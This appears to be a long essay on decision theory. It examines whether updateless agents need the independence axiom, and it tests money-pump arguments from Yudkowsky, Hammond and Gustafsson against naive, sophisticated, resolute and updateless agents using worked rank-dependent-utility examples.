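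The result applies to an agent that has finitely many policies but may choose among them at random. The agent has infinitely many options, one for each way of dividing the probability among its policies, but the resulting lotteries form a compact set, so any continuous ranking of them includes a best one. For some rankings, the best lottery comes from a random choice that the agent strictly prefers to every fixed policy.

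### Which axioms does the agent use?

To have a best policy, the agent needs only completeness and transitivity if there are finitely many policies, though it may also need continuity if there are infinitely many. The agent doesn't need independence in either case, because the argument for a best policy doesn't involve mixing two lotteries with a third.

The procedure ranks policies only by the overall probabilities of their outcomes, so it uses reduction, which is not among the four axioms. An agent that dislikes waiting through several coin tosses can still follow the procedure, but its outcomes must include the wait.

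The procedure also takes the prior as given. In Dai's original definition, a prior appeared only when the agent's preferences about one possible universe did not depend on what happened in the others. Garrabrant's agent has a prior either way. It can assign probabilities to heads and tails even when what it wants on heads depends on what it gets on tails.

Another participant in the 2022 discussion thought that even a ranking of lotteries might be too strong a requirement. An updateless agent makes a single decision, the choice of a policy, so it has no other decision for this one to be coherent with. Asking whether its preferences among lower-ranked policies are coherent amounts to asking what it would do if someone prohibited most of its policies just before it chose. Garrabrant agreed. For one fixed problem, the agent needs only a top choice. But a designer who doesn't know what problem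 the agent will face has to give it some way of choosing from many different sets of policies, which a ranking provides.

### Three rankings of the same two lotteries

According to the LessWrong Wiki's page on *Counterfactual Mugging*, UDT pays, but whether updateless agents in general pay depends on how they rank the lotteries. In Dai's version, paying gives the agent an even chance of ending with a balance of 0 or 10,100, while refusing leaves it with 100 for certain.

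Take three agents that care only about their balance. The first ranks lotteries by expected value and the third by worst outcome. The second uses rank-dependent utility, a rule that the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982. It orders the outcomes from worst to best, x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, and gives a lottery the value

u(x₁) + w(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Here Pᵢ is the probability of doing at least as well as xᵢ, and the function w turns this probability into a weight. The agent counts the worst outcome in full, because it is sure to do at least that well, and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by w(Pᵢ). If w(p) = p, the value is ordinary expected utility. If w(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because it gives an even chance of an improvement a weight of only a quarter.

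If utility equals the balance, this agent values paying at 0 + (½)² × 10,100 = 2,525. The last column of the table shows what each agent would do if it updated on heads before applying the same ranking.

| Ranking | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Updateless agent | Updating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5,050 | 100 | Pays | Refuses |
| Rank-dependent, weight p² | 2,525 | 100 | Pays | Refuses |
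| Worst outcome | 0 | 100 | Refuses | Refuses |

All the updating agents refuse, because on heads they compare only a certain 0 with a certain 100. An updateless agent still counts the 10,100 it would have had on tails. Whether the chance of 10,100 is worth the risk of ending with nothing depends on the agent's ranking of lotteries.

A rank-dependent agent refuses to pay if it is cautious enough. With a weight of p⁶, an even chance counts for 1/64, so paying is worth about 158 and the agent still pays, since refusing is worth 100. With a weight of p⁷, paying is worth about 79 and it refuses. Cautious agents also need Omega to be slightly more reliable. If Omega predicts correctly with probability r, an agent with weight p² values paying at 25 + 2,500r² and refusing at 100 + 2,500(1 − r)². It pays if r is above 0.515, compared with 0.505 for an agent that uses expected value. An agent that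 looks only at the worst outcome refuses however reliable Omega is.

Expected utility doesn't settle the case either. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a post on LessWrong, justifies paying with the inequality 0.5U(−$100) + 0.5U(+$10,000) > 0, but whether this holds depends on U. Suppose an agent has $100 and assigns utility 0 to a balance of $0, 1 to $100, and 1.9 to $10,100. Paying has an expected utility of 0.95 and refusing has a utility of 1, so the agent refuses, although it is updateless and satisfies all four axioms. An agent might have such utilities if it needed its last $100 for food.

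### A real violation of independence

In counterfactual mugging, the agent with weight p² makes the same choice as the agent that uses expected value. We need more than one pair of lotteries to tell whether the p² agent violates independence. *On The Independence Axiom* discusses a version of the Allais problem with prizes of $1 million and $5 million. Suppose the agent assigns utility 0 to nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million. The table compares its value for each lottery with the expected utility.

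| Lottery | Calculation with weight p² | Rank-dependent value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | 0.99² + 0.10² | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11² | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.10² + 0.10² | 0.02 | 0.20 |

In the second row, the agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of getting $5 million. The agent squares these two probabilities and adds the results, because the step from nothing to $1 million and the step from $1 million to $5 million are each worth one unit of utility. The 1 per cent chance of nothing makes the certain million slightly better. When the agent will probably get nothing either way, it prefers the chance of $5 million.

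Let A be $1 million for certain, and let B be a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. Each mixture gives A or B probability 0.11 and a third lottery, C, probability 0.89. If C is $1 million for certain, the mixtures are the lotteries in the first two rows, and the agent prefers the one with A. If C is nothing, they are the lotteries in the last two rows, and the agent prefers the one with B. Independence requires the same preference for every C, so the agent violates it. On its own, B is worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, to this agent, and A is worth 1, so it prefers B.

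One reply, from a critic in the comments under *On The Independence Axiom*, is that getting nothing after passing up a certain million might bring extra disappointment, which would make it a different outcome from simply getting nothing. An agent that feels such disappointment can make both choices while maximising expected utility. With the utilities above, it must assign the disappointing outcome a utility below −9. The gamble with the 89 per cent chance of $1 million then has an expected utility below 0.20 + 0.89 − 0.09 = 1, which is the utility of the certain million.

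The post's author objected that if we may always describe outcomes more finely, no behaviour could violate the axiom. This is a problem when we want to infer an agent's preferences from its choices. A reader suggested separating the two explanations by having people choose on behalf of a charity without learning the result, so that they couldn't be disappointed by it. The author liked the idea but knew of no such study. We don't need to infer the preferences of the agent with weight p². It cares only about money, so its outcomes are sums of money and its ranking violates independence. It can still rank any finite set of policies and follow the best one.

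### Choosing one action at a time

Independence does make it easier to find the best policy. Suppose nobody predicts the agent, so that what it would do after one observation has no effect on what happens after any other, and its policy doesn't affect which observation it makes. The expected utility of a policy π is then

EU(π) = Σ P(o) E[u | o, π(o)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations o, and E[u | o, π(o)] is the expected utility of taking the action π(o) after observing o. Each term depends on only one of the policy's actions. The agent can therefore make each term as large as possible on its own, and the resulting actions together form a best policy. With 20 possible observations and two actions for each, it has to evaluate 40 terms, although there are 1,048,576 policies.

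When a predictor is involved, the terms of the expected utility sum can't be maximised separately. In counterfactual mugging, the term for tails depends on what the agent would do on heads, so the agent has to compare whole policies even if it maximises expected utility.

Without independence, the agent may have to compare whole policies even when nobody predicts it. Suppose someone draws one of 100 tickets. On 89 of them, the agent receives a fixed prize (C). On the other 11, it hears "choose" and can take either $1 million for certain (A) or a 10/11 chance of $5 million (B). If the fixed prize is $1 million, the best policy for the agent with weight p² is to take the certain million, which has a value of 1, compared with 0.9901 for gambling. If the fixed prize is nothing, the best policy is to gamble, which has a value of 0.02, compared with 0.0121 for taking the million. The agent hears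 the same word and has the same options in both cases, and it can't affect the fixed prize, but it has to know what that prize is to choose the best policy. If it compared only A and B, it would gamble even when the fixed prize is $1 million.

Improving a policy by changing one action at a time can also fail. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip. Whether it sees heads or tails, it can take a payment worth 1 or gamble on a second fair coin for a payment worth 5 or nothing.

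| Policy | Rank-dependent value, weight p² | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payment both times | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble on one side of the coin only | 0.8125 | 1.75 |
| Gamble on both sides | 1.25 | 2.5 |

"Both times" means whichever way the first coin lands. For the agent that maximises expected utility, each change from the sure payment to the gamble is an improvement. The agent with weight p² does worse if it changes only one action, but better if it changes both. If it started with the sure payments and changed one action at a time, only when that change helped, it would never reach its best policy.

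Some rankings that violate independence avoid this trouble. To choose one action at a time, an agent needs only half of the axiom, which says that if A is at least as good as B, then A mixed with C is no worse than B mixed with C in the same proportion. Improving the actions one by one then never lowers the policy in the ranking. An agent that ranks lotteries by their worst outcome meets this condition but violates independence. It prefers a certain 100 to a certain 50, but is indifferent between them once each is mixed with a chance of 0. If nobody predicts this agent, it will always end up with a best policy by choosing the action with the best worst outcome after each observation.

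### When the common part is not common

People sometimes cite counterfactual mugging as a violation of independence. The agent prefers keeping 100 to having 0, so independence requires it to keep that preference when each outcome is mixed, half and half, with what happens on tails. But an updateless agent that pays chooses the mixture with 0, so it seems to violate the axiom.

The argument fails because what happens on tails is different in the two mixtures. If the agent would pay, its balance on tails is 10,100. If it would refuse, its balance on tails is 100. The lotteries are

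- pay: ½ × (balance of 0) + ½ × (balance of 10,100)
- refuse: ½ × (balance of 100) + ½ × (balance of 100).

Independence concerns two lotteries that are each mixed with the same third lottery C, and here the two mixtures share no such C. The agent that ranks by expected value pays, and its ranking satisfies independence for all lotteries, so paying cannot violate the axiom. But with the 100 tickets, the fixed prize is the same whatever the agent would choose, so the agent with weight p² violates the axiom when it lets that prize reverse its choice.

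*On The Independence Axiom* does not distinguish the two cases. Its author argues that independence requires an agent to evaluate each branch by itself, whereas an updateless agent evaluates its action on heads together with its action on tails. In a 2026 comment, a reader replied that UDT violates only "common sense independence". On this view, the agent's separate actions may look like violations to a causal decision theorist, but when the agent chooses a policy, it has a numerical utility function and obeys the axiom. The author accepted that a UDT agent's preferences among policies could satisfy independence, but said that economists and others apply the axiom to individual choices, and that it fails there.

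The reader was right about UDT in its usual form, since an agent that maximises expected utility over policies satisfies independence among the lotteries those policies yield. But it satisfies the axiom because its designers gave it a utility function. The agent with weight p² also chooses a policy from its prior and keeps to it, yet its ranking violates independence among policies as well. So being updateless neither rules out independence nor requires it. The author's point about individual choices shows only that someone who looks at one branch at a time may misdescribe what a UDT agent compares.

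### Two separate questions

In another comment under the post, its author distinguished two questions. The first is how an agent should value a probability distribution over outcomes, which is the subject of the debate about independence. The second is which distribution each action leads to, and causal, evidential, functional and updateless decision theory disagree about this. The author held that any answer to one is compatible with any answer to the other. For example, economists usually combine causal reasoning with expected utility, but someone could instead combine it with a different way of valuing lotteries.

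The results for counterfactual mugging fit this view. Garrabrant's proposal relies on this view because he keeps the updateless answer to one question and leaves the other open.

For an updating agent, the answers may not combine so freely. Suppose the agent with weight p² plans to take the certain million if it hears "choose", because the fixed prize on the other tickets is also $1 million. If it updates on hearing the word, it ignores those tickets, compares 1 with about 1.65, and gambles. Someone who foresees this change of mind may be able to charge the agent for it. The updateless agent ranks lotteries the same way, but it does not rank its options again when it hears the word, so it takes the million as planned.

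## Do the money-pump arguments for independence assume that agents update?

An agent that changes its mind partway through a gamble can lose money to anyone who foresees the change. Money-pump arguments for independence are meant to show that every agent that violates the axiom can lose money this way. They work against an agent that re-ranks its remaining options after each observation, ignoring the possibilities that have been ruled out, but not against one that keeps to the policy it ranked highest at the start.

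### The coin and the switch

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, builds his argument on four gambles, which are a variant of Allais's.

| Gamble | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1B | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 2A | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2B | 45% | 0% | 55% |

Most people prefer 1A to 1B, and 2B to 2A. Independence forbids this combination of preferences, because each gamble in the second pair is the same as a 50 per cent chance of playing the corresponding gamble in the first pair and otherwise getting nothing. An agent that maximises expected utility prefers 1B and 2B if an extra $4 million would improve its life by more than one-ninth as much as the first million, and 1A and 2A if the improvement would be smaller.

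To make an agent with the popular preferences pay for them, Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two settings, A and B:

1. The switch is set to A. In one minute, he will toss a coin. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails it gets 1A or 1B, depending on the switch.
2. Before the toss, leaving the switch at A amounts to gamble 2A, and throwing it to B amounts to 2B. The agent prefers 2B, so it pays a penny to throw the switch.
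3. The coin lands tails. The switch now gives the agent 1B. It prefers 1A, so it pays another penny to set the switch back.

The switch is back where it started, and the agent is two pennies poorer. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have lost one penny and won nothing. It would have done better to leave the switch alone, whichever way the coin landed.

The third step assumes that people would rank 1A and 1B the same way after a coin toss that could have left them with nothing as they would with no coin. Yudkowsky makes this assumption in passing. "Having observed the coin and updated on its state", he writes, the agent now sees a 90 per cent chance of $5 million and a 10 per cent chance of nothing, and by hypothesis it would prefer a certain $1 million. But the hypothesis was about people who choose between 1A and 1B outright.

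An updateless agent has no quarrel with the new probabilities. It can see that the coin landed tails, and it knows that the switch now gives it a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. But it doesn't rank 1A against 1B at this point. Before the toss, it ranked three policies:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch at A | Nothing | $1 million |
| Throw it to B and leave it there | Lose a penny | 90% chance of $5 million, less a penny |
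| Throw it to B, then set it back | Lose a penny | $1 million, less two pennies |

The third policy is worse than the first however the coin lands, so the agent won't choose it. The second is gamble 2B less a penny, which the agent prefers to 2A. It therefore pays the first penny and refuses to pay the second. It would also take 1A over 1B if offered the choice outright, so it has both of the popular preferences. Yudkowsky's offers cost it only a penny, and it gets a lottery it prefers in return.

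Yudkowsky considers two other defences of the popular preferences. One is that certainty helps people plan, to which he replies that nobody can plan much in a minute. The other is that people enjoy feeling certain, to which he replies that a minute's enjoyment is unlikely to be worth the chance of another $4 million. The updateless agent needs neither defence, because it may care only about money. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he offers the arguments in his essay as reasons to expect that a proof exists, not as proofs themselves.

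### Garrabrant's charge

In a 2022 comment, Garrabrant quotes Yudkowsky's sentence about observing the coin and calls it the mistake. As far as he knows, every argument for utility assumes or implies that after observing something, an agent stops caring about the possible worlds where the observation went differently. *On The Independence Axiom* equates ceasing to care about those worlds with evaluating a gamble one branch at a time.

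The charge is about arguments for the axioms, not about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem itself, which involves no observations.

One reader was surprised by the charge, because an agent that has seen tails can't affect what happens on heads, so it seems crazy for the agent to let heads influence its choice. Garrabrant replied that Yudkowsky's argument relies on a move that people already reject in other cases, so we should be open to agents that refuse to make it in the game with the switch. He said he was not claiming that other possible worlds matter directly in that game.

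This reply weakens the charge. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that updates forgoes a large gain because Omega can predict that it will refuse to pay. In the game with the switch, nobody predicts what the agent will do, so it doesn't forgo any such gain by updating. Its only reason for leaving the switch at B is that it ranked that policy highest before the toss. Garrabrant's comparison shows that the argument depends on a premise that some agents reject, but it doesn't show that they are right to reject it in this game.

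### Hammond's theorem

Yudkowsky's game is a single example, but the economist Peter Hammond proved a general result in 1988. In the terms used here, an agent whose choices satisfy dynamic consistency, separability and reduction must also satisfy independence. A decision tree with one chance event and one choice shows why.

Take any lotteries A, B and C, and any probability p above zero. With probability p, the agent reaches a point where it chooses between A and B. Otherwise it gets C. Its two possible plans are to choose A at that point and to choose B.

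1. By reduction, the agent judges the first plan as the lottery pA + (1 − p)C and the second as pB + (1 − p)C.
2. By dynamic consistency, the agent takes A at the choice point exactly when it ranked the first plan above the second at the start.
3. By separability, it takes A at the choice point exactly when it would take A over B if there had been no chance event.

So the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C, which is the independence axiom. To allow for ties, "takes A" must mean that the agent is willing to take A and unwilling to take B. In Yudkowsky's game, A is $1 million for certain, B is the 90 per cent chance of $5 million, C is nothing, and p is one half.

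Only the third step uses separability. Without it, the first two steps still link the agent's choice after the chance event to its ranking of the plans. But nothing links either of these to its preference in a direct choice between A and B, so the agent can prefer A to B but prefer the mixture with B to the mixture with A.

Hammond's names for his premises differ from those in *On The Independence Axiom*. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a Hammond-approved, AI-written summary of his paper. According to this summary, "consistency" means that the agent treats the rest of a tree as it would if that were the whole problem, which is separability. "Consequentialism" means that if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both. An agent that meets this condition ends up with the same lottery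 whether it moves through a tree step by step or picks a whole plan at once, so the condition covers both dynamic consistency and reduction. *On The Independence Axiom* uses "consequentialism" for separability and doesn't list reduction as a premise.

The original theorem proves more than independence. Hammond requires the agent to have a rule that gives at least one acceptable option at every choice point in every finite tree. Together with the other premises, this implies that a complete and transitive ranking can describe the agent's behaviour. If it is also true that small changes in the odds never make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable, the agent maximises expected utility.

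In a later paper, Hammond derives independence differently, by asking which preferences let an agent behave in a way that we can explain as avoiding regrettable consequences wherever they are predictable. The answer again includes complete and transitive rankings that satisfy independence. But the argument starts from a family of conditional rankings, and an updateless agent has a single ranking of whole policies, so the result may not apply to such an agent.

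### Giving up one premise

Since the three premises together imply independence, an agent that violates independence must give up at least one of them. The rank-dependent agent with weight p² illustrates each case. In the earlier draw from 100 tickets, 89 pay $1 million and the other 11 let the agent choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, the agent values the safe plan at 1 and the risky plan at 0.9901. After drawing one of the 11 tickets, if it considers only what it can still get, it values the million at 1 and the gamble at about 1.653.

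A naive agent ranks the plans at the start and sets out on the best one without asking whether it will follow through. It plans to take the million, but when it draws one of the 11 tickets, it ranks its options again and gambles, which violates dynamic consistency.

A sophisticated agent also ranks its options again after the draw, but it foresees that it will then gamble if it can, so it doesn't adopt the safe plan. *On The Independence Axiom* calls this agent self-consistent because it carries out every plan it adopts. But dynamic consistency, as defined here, requires an agent to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. The sophisticated agent judges the safe plan best and doesn't carry it out, so it gives up the same premise as the naive agent.

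The philosopher Edward McClennen described resolute agents in a 1990 book. A resolute agent chooses the safe plan, then takes the million without ranking its options again. This violates separability, because the agent's choice on the 11 tickets depends on what the other 89 would have paid.

An updateless agent also gives up separability, and it behaves like a resolute agent if it knows about the draw beforehand. The two can differ if they learn of the arrangement late. Suppose the agent hears of the tickets only after it has drawn one of the 11. A resolute agent has no earlier plan to keep to, so it gambles. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best by its prior, in which the draw was still open, so it takes the million. Counterfactual mugging has the same form, because Omega explains the arrangement only after the coin has landed.

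An agent can also give up separability by letting its later preferences depend on the risks it ran earlier. Machina (1989) defended this option in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. On his view, an agent that violates independence can regard a risk that did not materialise as something it has borne, or consumed, rather than as irrelevant. The agent then still prefers the million after the draw, as it had planned.

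The remaining option is to give up reduction. Suppose the agent values the gamble on the 11 tickets first, at 1.653, and treats it as a prize with that utility. It then values the whole draw as an 89 per cent chance of 1 and an 11 per cent chance of 1.653, which gives

1 + 0.11² × 0.653 = 1.008.

The agent prefers the risky plan both before and after the draw, so it has no reason to switch. But it values the same overall chances at 0.9901 when a single draw settles everything, so its valuation depends on the number of stages. Garrabrant's procedure relies on reduction, which rules out that dependence.

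### Two sequences of offers

The example of the agent with weight p² needs the draw from 100 tickets because the agent's preference doesn't reverse between Yudkowsky's own pairs of gambles. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, it values 1A at 1 and 1B at 1.62, and 2A at 0.25 and 2B at 0.405, so it prefers the gamble with the larger prize in both pairs. Halving the chance of winning divides its value for either gamble by four, so no choice of utilities for the prizes would produce a reversal.

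If the agent instead weights probability p by p/(2 − p) and assigns $5 million a utility of only 1.18, it has the popular preferences. It values 1A at 1 and 1B at about 0.965, but 2A at about 0.333 and 2B at about 0.343. If it updates, it will pay both of Yudkowsky's pennies.

Now return to weight p² and the 100 tickets. Suppose the agent starts with the risky plan. Each payment costs it 0.005 units of utility, where one unit is the difference between nothing and $1 million. A trader tells it in advance about two offers:

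1. Before the draw, it can pay to swap the risky plan for the safe one.
2. If it accepts and then draws one of the 11 tickets, it can pay again to swap the million for the gamble.

The naive agent accepts the first offer because it values the safe plan at 0.995 after the payment and the risky plan at 0.9901. If it then draws one of the 11 tickets, it values the gamble at 1.653 and the million at 1, so it also accepts the second offer. It ends up with the gamble it started with, having paid once if it drew one of the 89 tickets and twice if it drew one of the 11. Valued from the start, this result is worth about 0.985, less than if the agent had refused both offers. The trader could have charged nearly 0.0099 for the first swap and nearly 0.653 for the second.

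The updateless and resolute agents both accept the first offer and refuse the second. Each ends with the safe plan, whose value of 0.995 is the best it could get.

The sophisticated agent refuses the first offer because it foresees that it would accept the second. It keeps the risky plan and pays nothing. *On The Independence Axiom* originally took this kind of behaviour to show that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps. In a 2026 comment on the post, Elliott Thornley pointed out that this is wrong on the usual definition. An agent is money-pumped if it pays for something it could have kept for free, even if it never goes back and forth between two plans.

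A second sequence of offers shows how the sophisticated agent loses. This time it starts with the safe plan:

1. Before the draw, it can pay 0.005 to lock in the safe plan, so that it will receive no more offers.
2. If it doesn't pay and then draws one of the 11 tickets, it can swap the million for the gamble at no charge.

The sophisticated agent foresees that it would accept the free swap, so refusing to pay amounts to choosing the risky plan, worth 0.9901. Paying gets it the safe plan and a value of 0.995, so it pays. But it already had the safe plan and could have kept it without paying by refusing both offers. *On The Independence Axiom* accepts Thornley's correction and has an added note saying that sophisticated choice is open to exploitation and resolute choice is not.

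The naive agent doesn't pay in this sequence. It intends to refuse both offers, but then swaps the million for the gamble if it gets the chance.

| Agent | Premise it gives up | First sequence | Second sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Dynamic consistency | Pays for both swaps (0.985) | Pays nothing, ends with the risky plan (0.9901) |
| Sophisticated | Dynamic consistency | Refuses the first swap (0.9901) | Pays to lock in the safe plan (0.995) |
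| Resolute | Separability | Pays for the first swap only (0.995) | Refuses both offers (1) |
| Updateless | Separability | Pays for the first swap only (0.995) | Refuses both offers (1) |

The numbers in brackets are the values that the agent with weight p² assigns at the start to what it ends up with. All four agents rank lotteries the same way, but only the two that give up separability get the best available result in both sequences.

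### The premise in Gustafsson's version

The second sequence follows a general pattern in Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*. He takes an agent that prefers A to B but prefers pB + (1 − p)C to pA + (1 − p)C. The agent starts with the mixture that contains B and can pay a small sum to keep it. If it doesn't pay, it will have a chance to trade B for A later, so an agent that predicts its own choices will pay.

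Gustafsson explicitly lists Decision-Tree Separability among his argument's assumptions. According to this principle, the rational status of an option at a choice point doesn't depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. He assumes it in his arguments for the axioms and defends it in a separate chapter against resolute choice. Garrabrant's charge is therefore correct about Gustafsson's argument, which is much more careful than Yudkowsky's.

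Someone might object that the safe plan was never available to the sophisticated agent, because it could not make its later self refuse the swap. Gustafsson answers a similar objection to another of his money pumps. He agrees that paying is sensible for an agent with those preferences, but says the argument is aimed at the preferences, since they are why the agent cannot rely on itself. In the second sequence, though, the updateless agent has the same ranking of lotteries as the sophisticated agent and can rely on itself to refuse the swap. So the ranking leads to the loss only if the agent applies it again after the draw, to the possibilities that remain.

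Gustafsson has another money pump for Allais's preferences, in which the payments buy nothing at all. In a simplified version, a fair coin decides which of two lotteries the agent holds, and after the toss it can pay for a swap:

| Coin | Lottery the agent holds | Lottery it can swap for |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |
| Tails | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | $1 million for certain |

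If the agent with weight p² updates on the coin, it wants to swap in either case, since it prefers a value of 0.02 to 0.0121 on heads and 1 to 0.9901 on tails. But whether it always swaps or never does, its overall chances are 5 per cent for $5 million, 50 per cent for $1 million and 45 per cent for nothing. Paying for the swaps therefore just leaves it with less money in every case.

An updateless agent compares the policies before the toss. Leaving payments aside, never swapping and always swapping are each worth 0.305 to it, swapping only on heads is worth 0.307, and swapping only on tails is worth 0.308. If the fee is small, the agent pays for the swap on tails and refuses it on heads. Someone who watched it after heads would see it keep the 11 per cent chance of $1 million and might conclude that it prefers that lottery to the 10 per cent chance of $5 million, although it has the opposite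 preference in a straight choice between the two.

### Agents that no pump catches

Even an updating agent can violate independence without being vulnerable to Gustafsson's first money pump. His argument applies to agents that prefer A to B but prefer the mixture with B to the mixture with A. An agent that ranks lotteries by their worst outcome never reverses its preference this way. It prefers a certain 100 to a certain 50, but when each is mixed with a chance of 0, it is indifferent between the mixtures. It has no reason to pay to avoid its own later choice, because it ranks the plans that lead to 100 and 50 equally.

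Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs a version of independence that rules out this indifference too. To argue for that version, Gustafsson adds completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle, which says that making one possible prize worse makes the whole lottery worse. The dominance principle turns the indifference into a reversal:

1. The agent prefers 100 to 50, so it also prefers something slightly worse than 100, say 99, to 50.
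2. By the dominance principle, the mixture with 100 is better than the mixture with 99.
3. The mixture with 50 ties with the mixture with 100, so by transitivity it is also better than the mixture with 99.
4. The agent now prefers 99 to 50 but the mixture with 50 to the mixture with 99.

An agent that looks only at the worst outcome rejects the second step, because it considers a lottery that might pay 0 equally good whether the other prize is 99 or 100. Anyone who uses a money pump against this agent must first persuade it to accept the dominance principle. Gustafsson points out more generally, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, that versions of independence differ both in how much they support expected utility and in what it takes to defend them.

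Hammond's premises do exclude this agent if it updates. It ranks the plan that leads to 100 and the plan that leads to 50 equally, but at the choice point it is willing to carry out only one of them. This violates the strict form of dynamic consistency that the proof requires, although the agent loses nothing by it.

### Does time consistency already require independence?

A reader in the 2022 thread responded to Garrabrant's charge by arguing that an updateless agent must already accept independence, because otherwise it would not be consistent over time. On this reader's view, we can reasonably assume that an agent that doesn't accept independence isn't updateless, so Yudkowsky would be entitled to assume that it updates on the coin.

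Consistency over time does not imply independence by itself, though it does for an agent that also satisfies separability and reduction. Sarin and Wakker (1998) note that an expected utility maximiser does what it planned, while a naive use of other theories leads to inconsistent behaviour, and they consider this a significant argument for expected utility. But Hammond's proof assumes separability as well as dynamic consistency, and an updateless agent rejects separability. The updateless agent with weight p² is a counterexample to the reader's claim. It makes the first swap and refuses the second, as it planned, yet its ranking violates independence.

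Independence also doesn't guarantee consistency over time. An agent that maximises expected utility satisfies independence, but if it updates, it still breaks its plan to pay in counterfactual mugging once it sees the coin land heads. Counterfactual mugging doesn't fit into Hammond's trees, where each path ends in a fixed consequence, because what the agent receives on tails depends on what it would do on heads.

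## Why keep to a policy after learning what happened?

An agent that keeps to its policy escapes the money pump, but it must turn down something it seems to want. Suppose the agent with weight p² has drawn one of the 11 tickets. It can take $1 million, which it values at 1, or a gamble that it would value at about 1.65 in a direct choice. Nobody will punish it for gambling, and it can no longer draw any of the other 89 tickets, which pay $1 million. If taking the million is irrational at this point, the money-pump argument succeeds, because an agent that violates independence must either choose irrationally or lose money to a trader.

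### The case for resolute choice

Schwarz's *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* summarises a well-known argument that people whose preferences violate the axioms are disposed to make a series of choices that is sure to leave them worse off than they could have been. Resolute choice is a reply to this argument. In the second of the trader's two sequences, the resolute agent kept the safe plan for free, while the sophisticated agent paid to keep it.

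*On The Independence Axiom*, which draws on McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, also compares resolute choice to keeping a commitment that has become a burden. People often do this because the commitment was the best one to make at the time. But most commitments involve someone who relies on them or a reputation to protect. The agent with the winning ticket has promised nothing to anyone, so the comparison gives resolute choice only limited support.

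The resolute agent does better if we judge its policy by the prospects at the start. But after the draw, someone who considers only what is still possible will say that the agent gave up a gamble worth 1.65 for a prize worth 1. The case for resolute choice therefore needs a reason to judge by the prospects at the start.

### The mother who will not toss again

Machina supports his view that risks already borne still matter with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, a daughter and a son. She would be equally happy for either to have it, but she prefers tossing a fair coin to giving it to one of them outright. The daughter wins the toss. The son then points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

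If the mother cares only about who gets the treat, her preferences violate independence. She is indifferent between giving it to her son and giving it to her daughter, so independence implies that a coin toss is exactly as good as either, but she prefers the toss. Separability would also oblige her to accept the son's argument for another toss after he loses. She can still either give the treat to the daughter or toss again, and she prefers to toss. He could repeat the argument after every loss until he won.

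Her refusal makes sense when judged from before the first toss. If her policy were to toss once more whenever the son lost the first toss, his chance would be ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and she wants it to be ½. She also has no temptation to resist, because once the coin has landed, she wants the daughter to have the treat.

A defender of expected utility can agree with the mother and keep the axiom. She presumably cares about fairness, so "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the daughter gets it because her mother picked her" are different outcomes. If she gives the first a higher utility, she can maximise expected utility and still refuse the second toss. The agent with weight p² can't use this defence, because it cares only about how much money it ends up with. So the example makes it plausible that the past can matter to a choice, but doesn't show why it should matter to this agent.

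### Gustafsson's dilemma

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks what a resolute agent's preferences are when it is time to carry out the plan. If the agent prefers to abandon the plan but follows it anyway, it acts against its preferences. If it now prefers to follow the plan, it has changed its preferences, and the original ones still need a defence.

Gustafsson considers it irrational to act against one's preferences at the moment of choice. An outcome already includes everything the agent cares about, so nothing else could justify following the plan against those preferences. Someone might reply that following the plan is still better than what the agent would have got without ever adopting it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan at the start, but the agent is now choosing between following the plan and abandoning it, and prefers to abandon it.

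An agent could avoid the conflict by changing its preferences, but Gustafsson says that if it has to do this to escape exploitation, that counts against the preferences it had. He adds that changing them is an extra option, which should appear in the decision tree and might have a cost. In the trader's second sequence, the sophisticated agent could pay 0.005 to lock in the safe plan. If changing its preferences cost 0.006, it would rather pay the trader, and the money pump would still work.

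There are other accounts of resolute choice, and Gustafsson rejects them too:

- Adopting a plan might make the agent unable to depart from it. But people who have made a plan normally can depart from it, and removing that ability would again be an extra option with a possible cost.
- The agent might have a second-order preference for being steadfast. But if it cares about being steadfast, that belongs among its ordinary preferences, which are the ones the axioms concern.
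- The agent might count "the million, as planned" and "the gamble, against the plan" as outcomes in their own right. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about this for its own sake, since the bare fact of having made a plan is no reason to follow it. Caring about not being the victim of a money pump is no better, because a lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

He also discusses agents that follow a plan only when they don't prefer to depart from it. They would still fall for money pumps like the trader's, where they do prefer to depart.

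### Preferences about whole policies

An updateless agent seems to avoid both halves of the dilemma. It uses its prior to rank the lotteries that whole policies yield, and it never had a separate ranking for after the draw. Before and after the draw, it values the safe policy at 1 and the risky policy at 0.9901. So when it takes the million, it is acting on preferences it has not changed.

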